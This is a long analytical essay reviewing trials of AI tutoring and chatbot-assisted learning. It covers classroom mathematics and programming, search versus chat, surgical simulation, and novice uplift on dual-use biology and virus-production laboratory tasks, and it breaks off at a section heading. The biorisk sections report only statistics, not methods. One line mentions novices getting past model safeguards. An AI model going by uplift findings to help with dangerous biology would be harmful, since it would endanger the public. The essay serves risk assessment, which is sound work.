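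*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone that tested an AI tutor without adding lessons. The researchers enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes and asked half of the classes to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils used Guided Learning, a feature that guides them with questions and mostly avoids giving answers. Scores rose by 0.26 SD more in the classes with Gemini than in the others (p = 0.029). Because the researchers randomized whole classes, the estimate is less precise than if they had randomized the same number of pupils individually, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.49.

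Google DeepMind (2026) analysed more than 113,000 interactions from the trial. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. Most chatbots behave very differently by default, so the result is better evidence for a tutor that makes pupils do the work than for a chatbot that simply answers. The control classes had normal lessons, and the trial doesn't show what they would have gained from better textbooks.

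Google makes LearnLM and ran both trials of it, and Handshake AI ran and funded *StudentBench*. Handshake AI did not make any of the tutors it tested, but it did build the benchmark it is promoting. Companies are more likely to start trials they expect to go well and to publicize the ones that do. As safeguards, the Sierra Leone team registered its plan in advance, and Northcutt and colleagues released their data and code. The Sierra Leone data are not public, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials. Independent replications of both results would be reassuring, but the gains are similar to those that university researchers have found, so there is no particular sign that the companies inflated them.

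### Trials that found nothing

The evidence looks weaker in programming, where researchers have studied AI assistance the most. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 comparisons from ten studies, with 1,069 learners. Those who had learned with AI scored 0.14 SD higher in exams (interval −0.18 to 0.47). When the exam barred AI, the estimate was −0.06 SD (interval −0.36 to 0.24).

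This is consistent with the average of 0.19 SD from the 14 trials, because both intervals include it. Six of the ten studies did not assign learners at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. But programming may be a harder case for AI tutoring, because students learn to program by writing programs, and an AI assistant can write them instead, much as ChatGPT could answer the Esperanto questions. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann et al., 2024), one of the studies in Contractor and Reyes's average, did find gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD in two experiments with German students learning Python, but the experiments were small and neither gain was statistically significant.

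A study may also find no effect because students never open the tutor. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran trials of an AI reading platform in two American school districts. Every child had access to the platform and was meant to get at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some children also had a person with them to keep them engaged, while the control group worked alone.

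In the control group, 39% of the children in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the company behind the platform says that children need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. Having a person there added between one and four and a half minutes a week and did not improve reading scores. Because all the children had access to the AI, these trials did not test how well it teaches, but they show that children may barely use a tutor that their school provides.

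Adults can be just as indifferent. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes a free online programming course with 5,831 active students. Of these, 3,581 were given access to GPT-4 through a button on the course page and were told about it by email, but only 14% of them used it in the nine days before the midterm exam. When teachers in Sierra Leone built Gemini into lessons, 69% of pupils used it, about the same share as among Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates.

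Low take-up matters a lot to a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor, because the benefit it can expect is averaged over all pupils, including those who ignore the tutor. It matters less for the repackaging claim, because someone who opens a chatbot to learn something is already a user, and the averages in these trials, if anything, underestimate the benefit to users. However, the children who used the reading platform were also more likely to be good readers already, so those who gained most may have been the ones who needed it least, as with the Kenyan textbooks.

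### Old models and new ones

Most of these trials tested models that are well out of date. Lehmann and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Berlin experiment and Gan's trial used versions of GPT-4, and the Harvard tutor used a model available in 2023. Nearly all the programming studies that Maier and colleagues pooled used OpenAI models, and none of the studies came out after 2025. *StudentBench* is much more recent than the others, but its models still predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which appeared in September 2026.

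The trials so far give little sign that newer models teach much better. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced gains about the same size as GPT-4o's. In *StudentBench*, Google's small open-weight model Gemma 4 31B passed a test of equivalence with human tutors, at about seven cents a session. This was one of several such tests, with no correction for their number, so the result may be partly luck. Some models whose lesson plans and practice questions expert tutors rated poorly still raised scores about as much as human tutors did.

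Northcutt and colleagues think speed may be part of the reason. In the mathematics sessions, people whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, solved more practice questions and gained more. The study did not vary speed at random, so other differences between the models could account for this. Still, the pattern again suggests that the gains came from practice rather than from explanations.

The subject matter is probably another reason better models made little difference. Introductory Python, school mathematics and GRE questions were easy for these models, so a better one had few mistakes to avoid. Lehmann and colleagues confirmed that GPT-3.5 Turbo could solve every exercise in their experiments correctly. In a specialist subject, an older model would often have been wrong or vague, and a beginner would not have noticed. A newer model could make a large difference there, but none of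 these trials tested one on such material.

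## Doing better with help and learning from it

In most of these trials, students took the final test without the AI, because schools want to know what students can do alone. Students often perform far better while they still have it. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, warn against treating this assisted performance as evidence of learning.

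The apparent benefit of AI can be several times larger depending on what a study measures. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies that found an average effect of 0.7 SD on students' "academic performance", which they think probably reflects success at the immediate task. In the 14 trials that tested students without AI, the average effect was 0.19 SD. The two averages come from reviews that pooled different studies, so the type of test probably explains a lot of the gap but may not explain all of it.

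### Better practice and worse exams

Performance and learning can even move in opposite directions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another group used GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers and avoided direct solutions. The control group had only the textbook and their notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

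| Group | Practice score compared with control group | Exam score compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's average. If the control group had averaged 30 points out of 100 during practice, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 and the GPT Tutor group about 68.

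Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch, letting it solve problems they needed to solve themselves. This fits VanLehn's view that tutoring works largely by making students practise. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they may not have noticed the problem.

The GPT Tutor result matters at least as much for the repackaging claim. Students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice, but learned no more than students who had a textbook and notes. A critic could fairly cite this as evidence that even a carefully designed AI tutor added nothing measurable to ordinary sources. But that applies only to learning, since the AI greatly improved students' performance while they had it.

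Contractor and Reyes summarize several studies of how adults at work perform without AI after a period of using it, and the results are mixed. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. This may be because experienced lawyers can see why a draft is good. But Cruces and colleagues (2026) found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task, so experts aren't the only ones who learn from working with AI.

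### Signs of the same effect outside experiments

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in students' ordinary use of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. If AI was changing how students worked, the change should appear mainly in the word problems.

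Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. In a separate placement test on the same platform, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

Rismanchian and colleagues also found that on supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% fall would take a student from a 60% chance of being right to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, where students could use AI, the odds rose by 85% over the same period.

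This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the researchers did not know which students used AI. The estimated fall in supervised scores is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for scores that fell under supervision and rose without it.

### AI summaries compared with web links

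Bastani's students could get a chatbot to do their exercises. Someone who only wants to read about a subject has no exercises to hand over, so the harm might not extend to them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to test whether people learn less when an AI has already selected and summarized the information.

*Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* (Melumad) describes the usual set-up, in which participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either an LLM or ordinary Google links. They could take as long as they liked and then wrote advice to a friend. Those who used the LLM felt they had learned less, and their advice was shorter, more generic and less factual. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they also spent less time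 learning.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators rated advice based on LLM searches as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches. They were also less willing to follow it. The evaluators did not know how the writers had learned about the topic.

An obvious explanation is that ChatGPT gave people less information than the websites did. The experiments differ in how well they deal with this:

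- In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT, so the facts they saw could differ.
- In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and then all received the same prepared facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.
- In the third, people used either Google's ordinary links or its AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results page. This kept the search company the same, but not the facts.
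- In another, people used a version of ChatGPT that added live web links to its summaries. Once they had a summary, they had little interest in opening the links, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used Google.

Of these, only the second experiment clearly held the facts constant, and people who read the summary still did worse. More integration of the same content led to a worse result, which is the opposite of what the tutoring reply predicts.

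Melumad and Yun judged the depth of people's knowledge from self-reports and from the advice people wrote, not from a test. People may write short, generic advice because they know little or because they didn't try very hard. Hedrih points out that the participants were paid volunteers whose reward did not depend on the quality of their advice. A summary also shows many people the same wording, which would make their advice more alike even if they had understood the summary perfectly.

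Originality matters less for carrying out a known procedure than for writing an essay. But Melumad and Yun think LLMs may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things, so they would not accept that their result applies only to essays.

### Comparisons that found no difference

Several smaller studies have compared search with chat, and most of those that measured knowledge more directly found no loss from using chat. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), *Search or Chat?*, 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. They listed arguments for and against before and after the research. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users added 2.58. The two groups' reasoning scores were almost identical, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4.

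The 95% interval for the difference in new arguments, calculated from the published standard errors, is about −0.4 to 0.8. The chatbot users are therefore unlikely to have done worse by more than about 0.2 standard deviations. But most people already know the arguments about school uniforms, so participants had little to learn with either tool. The result is weaker evidence about subjects that are new to the reader.

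*Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) tested memory instead. Sixty people wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, using either the web or a chatbot whose answers they could check on the web. About half an hour later, they took a surprise memory test. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would remember less because they would put in less effort. The chatbot seemed to reduce their workload, but the two groups did about equally well on the test. With 30 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.7 SD.

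The other comparisons are also small or mixed:

- Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 students learn about the internet and the power grid, one with ChatGPT and the other with Google, for up to ten minutes each. Experts who graded the essays found no broad advantage for either tool, though students could refer to their notes while writing.
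- *Easy Come, Easy Go?*, a 2024 comparison of books, the web and a chatbot, found that all three groups built similarly deep maps of the concepts they had studied. Its results also suggest that people may remember less from a chatbot than from a book.
- Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had people research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a problem. As Marois and colleagues describe the results, ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations than Google users.

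Only the last of these clearly agrees with Melumad and Yun. Contractor and Reyes found that students with ChatGPT knew more than students who had only ordinary sources, including a search engine. The results may differ partly because Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop whenever they wanted, and those with AI stopped sooner. They may have learned at least as much per minute, but for fewer minutes. Time can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because chatbot users in the school-uniforms study spent longer than search users, 479 seconds against 329, and learned about the same amount.

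These studies give little reason to think that people generally learn much less from reading an AI's answer than from searching. They give better evidence that people who get an easy answer often put less work into what they do next.

### The effort that integration saves

Integrating information for people saves them the work of finding, comparing and organizing it, but they learn partly by doing that work. Melumad calls this work "friction", and psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" when they help people remember.

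Contractor and Reyes describe the trade-off with a simple model. A student divides effort between research and writing, and learns from both. An AI that explains things makes each unit of research more productive. An AI that writes the essay removes a reason to make an effort, because the essay will be good anyway. Whether the student learns more or less depends on which effect is larger:

learning = effort × learning per unit of effort.

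Suppose a chatbot makes each hour of study 30% more productive. A student who studies 90% as long as before learns 17% more (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17), while one who studies half as long learns 35% less (0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65). The chatbot adds the same benefit per hour in both cases, so a trial's result may depend on whether the researchers held study time constant.

An experiment by Ju (2023), which Marois and colleagues summarize, shows how much the kind of help can matter. Participants read an article, wrote a summary and then answered questions from memory. Those who had AI help with the summary recalled 25.1% less than people who worked alone, and those who had a chatbot guide their reading recalled 12% less. Both AI groups generally finished sooner.

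But not all effort teaches people something. An hour of opening useless search results may only tire them out, and too many sources can overwhelm a beginner. In the physics experiments, novices who only read a suitable text learned as much as those who also wrote essays or talked to a computer tutor. So the drawback is real, but its size depends on which work the AI takes over.

Researchers can also change how people use the same model. GPT Base and GPT Tutor both ran on GPT-4, but only GPT Base harmed exam scores. Hou's engineering students gained much more from a structured sequence of prompts than from using an AI assistant freely. Gentler methods have worked less well. Written advice did not help the Esperanto students, and web links did not get Melumad and Yun's participants to read the sources. It seems easier to change what the tool does than to persuade people to work harder with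 it, though these are only a few experiments.

A person using a chatbot for their own purposes would normally have something closer to GPT Base. They could ask it to quiz them or hold back answers, but would do so only if they wanted to learn.

### People who keep the assistant

Many people use a chatbot to get something done rather than to learn, and they can keep asking it until they finish. The relevant result for them is what they achieve with the AI compared with what they would have achieved using other sources. In Bastani's trial, that result is the 48% and 127% improvements in practice. The 17% loss in the exam shows what happens after the AI is taken away, so it is not evidence that AI provides no uplift to people who still have it.

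People worried about AI risk can make the opposite mistake of treating a novice's high score with AI as proof that the novice has become an expert or could repeat the work without AI.

Even someone who plans to keep using the assistant may need to learn something, because the model may refuse, the work may require hands-on skill or, most importantly, the model may be wrong. In an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), people made decisions using either AI search or ordinary web search. The AI users were faster, and about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped users notice errors and make more accurate decisions.

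Ordinary users usually have no such warning. Divekar and colleagues describe a problem that students had reported in earlier research: they need to know a subject to check an LLM's answers, but they can't safely learn the subject from the LLM until they can check them. This is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't recognize bad guidance. It is a reason to expect assisted performance to be fragile in long projects, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil all the later work, but not a reason to expect no uplift.

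### Novices with AI on biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured assisted performance in the field where the repackaging claim matters most. "In silico" means on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, including multiple-choice questions, written answers and coding projects, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use the internet but had to avoid LLMs, including Google's AI summaries. The other could use the internet and several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

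In Zhang and colleagues' main result, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since they label its interval that way. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4, which is still a far larger effect than in any of the tutoring trials.

| Type of task | Novices with internet | Novices with AI | Experts with internet |
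|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long design task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The very low scores in the internet group are partly due to the scoring. On the virology and pathogen questions, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and they got no credit for a question if they made a single mistake. But when the researchers gave partial credit, novices with AI still came closer to the right set of answers than the internet group did.

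The comparison with experts is less reliable. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices generally had ample time. Experts also outperformed the assisted novices on molecular biology questions, 32.5% to 25.3%.

### Models that did better without the novices

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult several models. On another set of questions about biology research, the best model scored 60.5%, while the assisted novices scored 42.2%.

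The novices scored 27.8% on one set of very hard exam questions, while the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model may be especially valuable on open-ended problems. However, a few participants discovered that some of the exam questions were online in full, which could have inflated the novices' scores. The researchers stopped collecting data on that set early because of this.

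When a model does better alone than with a novice, the novice probably isn't adding much. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that many answers seemed to contain text the models had written. About 80% of the novices with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions. In this study, the AI often did more to answer the questions for novices than to teach them.

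That makes it odd evidence for the tutoring reply. It shows a large uplift, but it doesn't show that the uplift came from people understanding more. Nobody tested the novices afterwards without AI, and Bastani's results give reason not to assume that they had learned much. This hardly matters for the strong form of the repackaging claim, because a model that selects the right information and applies it to a particular question has integrated that information, whether or not the user understands the answer.

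The study also offers some evidence about which part of integration helped. In the one set of tasks where AI made no reliable difference, Zhang and colleagues had given the novices the key published paper. They suggest that this turned a search problem into a reading problem and left the AI with less to add. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right source. But the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for this set, and some models refused to help.

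Correcting mistakes may have mattered too. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM to read the novices' responses, and the share in which it identified major error correction was 37 percentage points higher for people with AI. The interval is very wide, from 6 to 67 points. When asked what was most useful, only 12% of the novices chose error detection, while 35% chose explanations of concepts. People may enjoy explanations more than they benefit from them, which would fit the tutoring research.

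The novices with internet access might have failed because the answers were scattered across websites, required expert reasoning, or weren't online. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish that the AI only repackaged public facts. Amodei would expect the third explanation to be common.

### How far the result can be trusted

The large number of answers came from a small number of people. Ten novices, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the long coding and design tasks, and most of them did only one. This is convincing evidence that AI helped these people a lot on these questions, but it is less precise about how much AI would help people in general.

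Motivation may also have affected the size of the gap. Most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Someone who badly wanted the answer might have searched the web harder and been more accurate without AI. They might also have got more out of the models, so it is unclear whether the study overstates or understates the uplift for them.

Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, which suggests that refusals did not often force these novices to rely on their own knowledge. However, some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, and the models date from 2025.

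The novices' overconfidence is a better reason to doubt how much they could have done in practice. When novices with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without AI. The AI improved their judgement, but not enough for them to know when to trust an answer. A confident mistake on a test loses one question, but in a laboratory it could waste weeks of work, and the person would still have to carry out the next step by hand.

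## Whether explanation teaches work with the hands

Almost every study described so far ended in a written test, an essay or a computer exercise. The tutoring reply's fourth premise is that the benefit extends to the tasks that matter for biological risk, many of which are physical. Critics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubt that it does, because beginners lack tacit knowledge and cannot easily get it from explanations.

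### What a written conversation leaves out

A bread recipe tells the cook to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but a beginner doesn't know how that feels. An experienced baker standing nearby can press the dough and say that it needs five more minutes. In a written conversation, the beginner would have to describe the dough without knowing which details matter. A photograph would show the surface, but not how elastic the dough is.

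Hong and colleagues, who ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices, suggest that a demonstration may teach some biology skills better than text does, such as working without contaminating a sample or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

Other know-how is unwritten only because specialists never thought it worth writing down. A chatbot could pass it on if someone mentioned it in a forum post that ended up in the training data. Words can also convey some parts of physical tasks well, such as the order of the steps and the signs that a step has failed. The SecureBio co-author who compared LLMs with tutors had mostly needed that kind of help as a newcomer to a laboratory.

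Explanation could therefore help people finish a physical task by reducing wasted attempts, even if it doesn't improve their manual skill. For the repackaging claim, it hardly matters whether explanation improves skill or saves attempts, as long as researchers measure whether people can do the task and not only whether they can describe it.

### Dental students with videos and ChatGPT

Some evidence comes from training dentists and surgeons, who have to learn with their hands. In *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education* (2025), Huang, Wen and colleagues gave 187 dental students in China a week to learn an operation. All had instructional videos, and about half could also use ChatGPT-3.5, the free version, to ask about difficulties and check that they had the steps right. Everyone then performed the operation on a desktop virtual-reality simulator,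 which scored them automatically.

The students with ChatGPT averaged 73.1 points, and those with only videos averaged 65.5. The difference of 0.67 SD would move the median student to about the 75th percentile. The two groups had scored about the same on a theory test beforehand.

Most of the gain went to students with weaker spatial ability, as measured by a mental rotation test. In the lower half on that test, students with ChatGPT scored 70.2 and those without it scored 55.4. In the upper half, the scores were 76.6 and 73.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who have trouble working out a three-dimensional movement from a flat picture may need to be told what to look for. If so, the explanation made the demonstration easier to follow rather than replacing it, much as human tutors helped novices follow a physics text that was too hard for them.

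The trial has several weaknesses as a test of the fourth premise. The published results do not separate knowing the right steps from having steady hands, so ChatGPT may have improved only the first. The students with ChatGPT also reported more motivation by the end, and they may have spent more time studying. The control group got nothing in place of the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether a good written guide to the operation would have worked as well. The participants were fourth- and fifth-year students who had already taken the theory courses, so they knew the vocabulary and could ask precise questions, which a complete beginner often can't.

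### AI across health education

Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, reviewed 66 randomized trials with 4,911 students of medicine, nursing, dentistry and related subjects. These are the results that bear most on the fourth premise:

| Kind of AI and what the trials measured | Trials | Students | Average effect | 95% interval | Certainty |
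|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM study aids: knowledge | 12 | 955 | 0.53 SD | 0.13 to 0.94 | Very low |
| LLM study aids: confidence | 7 | 609 | 0.91 SD | 0.54 to 1.29 | Very low |
| LLM study aids: practical skills | 1 | 187 | 0.67 SD | 0.37 to 0.96 | Low |
| Other AI that guides a procedure: practical skills | 6 | 305 | 0.18 SD | −0.97 to 1.34 | Low |

LLMs do not teach practical skills better than they teach facts, and the evidence for practical skills is not stronger, though a quick look at the table could suggest both. The only trial of practical skills has the same number of students and the same effect as the one by Huang and colleagues, so it is almost certainly the same trial. Its certainty rating may be higher partly because reviewers lower the rating when trials disagree, which cannot happen with only one trial.

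The knowledge result is also uncertain. In seven of the 12 trials, the researchers had not adequately concealed which group the next student would join, so they could have steered stronger students into the AI group. When Lai and colleagues removed those seven, the other five showed no significant gain, though this may be because so few trials were left.

They also describe an earlier review of 11 trials of generative AI in medical education, which found better practical skills but no clear gain in knowledge. Its search ended in January 2025, before Huang and colleagues published, so it gives some separate support for the idea that AI can help with practical work. However, "practical skills" may not mean the same thing in the two reviews. Lai and colleagues put clinical skills in a separate category, where the average effect of LLM study aids was 0.49 SD, with an interval that starts at zero.

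The large effect on confidence could be a drawback. Novices in the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues were often sure of wrong answers, and a learner whose confidence grows faster than their skill may stop checking their work. None of the 66 trials followed students into real practice, so they could not show whether this happened.

### Software that measures movement

Researchers at McGill University have tested AI feedback on hand movements. Medical students remove a simulated brain tumour with two instruments attached to a virtual-reality simulator. Software compares their movements with those of experts and comments on problems such as bleeding or the force they apply. After several practice attempts, the students do a longer, more realistic operation without feedback. A program scores each attempt from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

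The first of these trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), had 70 students. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) had 97, and *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) had 87.

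| Trial | Comparison | Last practice attempt with feedback | Realistic operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues | Software after each attempt, or an expert by video link | Software 0.14, expert −0.62 | Software ahead by 0.53 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | Software during and after each attempt, or an expert in the room | Software ahead by 0.33 | Software −0.23, expert −0.26, no reliable difference |
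| Giglio and colleagues | Software during each attempt, or an expert who could see the errors it detected | Expert ahead by 0.26 | Expert ahead by 0.20 |

The scoring favours the software. The experts did not know what the program measured in the first trial and had no access to its measures in the second. In the later trials, the program that gave the feedback also produced the score. The tutoring literature has the same problem with narrow tests. Surgeons who did not know which group each participant was in rated videos of the realistic operation out of 7. The software group scored 4.63 and the expert group 4.40 in the first trial, and 4.30 and 4.11 in the second. Both differences were small, and neither was statistically reliable. In the second trial, the two raters gave the same score hardly more often than chance would predict.

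In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Surgeons rated participants taught by software 0.20 points higher than those taught by expert instructors, but the certainty was low and most of the difference came from one study with a high risk of bias. Hanna, Gad and colleagues conclude that the two methods were about equally effective.

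Training to meet a program's targets can also have side effects. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, reanalysed the first trial using 180 measures of the students' technique, only four of which the software had taught. Another 52 had changed in the software group but not in the group without feedback. Students who used the software damaged less healthy tissue, but they moved their main hand and removed the tumour more slowly, which took them further from the experts' standard. With so many measures, about nine would change by chance alone, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

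Giglio and colleagues came closest to holding content constant in a test of manual skill. In one group, a surgeon in training stood beside the student and repeated the software's instructions word for word. By the last practice attempt with feedback, these students were 0.23 points ahead of those who heard the same words from the software, a benefit that must have come from the person's presence or manner of speaking. The benefit was gone by the next attempt, which had no feedback. Students whose instructor could choose the words kept an advantage over the software group in the realistic operation, but one instructor taught all of them and may simply have been a good teacher.

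These systems measure the position and force of the instruments five times a second, while a chatbot normally depends on what the user types or photographs. But the trials are still evidence that words can improve work with the hands. The software that Yilmaz and colleagues tested had only six spoken instructions, but it could improve students' practice scores because it detected an error within about a second and immediately gave the relevant instruction. A chatbot can explain far more, but it usually has to wait for the user to notice that something is wrong.

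### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest test of the tutoring analogy because beginners had to do biology laboratory work themselves. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biology or a related science.

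Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented the laboratory stages of making a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, choose materials from a long list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but received only safety training.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. The 76 people in the control group had the internet, including videos and textbooks, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The other 77 had the same internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the assignment. The staff who assessed the results did not know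 who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants finished all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four participants with AI finished all three, as did five without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
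| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Cell culture was the task in which AI helped most clearly. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Their success rate was also higher (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The difference was significant among people with good attendance, but excluding those who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that randomization provides. On the bell-curve assumption, the difference among all participants corresponds to about 0.36 SD, well within the range of the classroom trials.

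Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all.

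People with AI also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. The steps overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already done the first five. When the researchers allowed for this by estimating how far people got in each task, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96%. Partial progress would matter more in a longer trial, since someone near the end of a procedure may need only a few more weeks to finish.

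The benefit is much smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues found for tasks on a computer, where novices with AI were more than three times as accurate. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap does not measure exactly how much harder it is to help with physical work. But it is a good reason not to assume that someone who can answer biology questions with a chatbot will do well in a laboratory.

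### Why so few successes settle so little

The trial can't prove that AI adds nothing to laboratory work, because only nine people finished the core tasks. They were 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead.

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. The biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group. The tasks were much harder for beginners than the researchers or the people they surveyed had predicted.

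The control group's success rate was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success would raise that rate to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

The laboratory trial could easily have missed a more modest benefit. AI raised students' unaided test scores by an average of 0.19 SD in the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled. The same gain in ability would raise the share of people finishing the core tasks from 6.6% to about 9.4%, a risk ratio of roughly 1.4, which is almost exactly the pooled estimate for a typical task. Both figures are so uncertain that the match is partly luck, but the laboratory result is compatible with AI helping about as much as it does in classrooms. A trial would need more than 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect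 an increase from 6.6% to 9.4%.

The trial provides evidence against very large effects. Hong and colleagues think their pooled analysis probably rules out an average benefit above 2.6 times for a single task. Amodei estimated that the models of mid-2025 were doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some areas. The interval from the pooled analysis includes a doubling but not a tripling. However, Amodei may have had other tasks in mind, and AI could help more with one task than it does on average.

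### Which obstacles were physical

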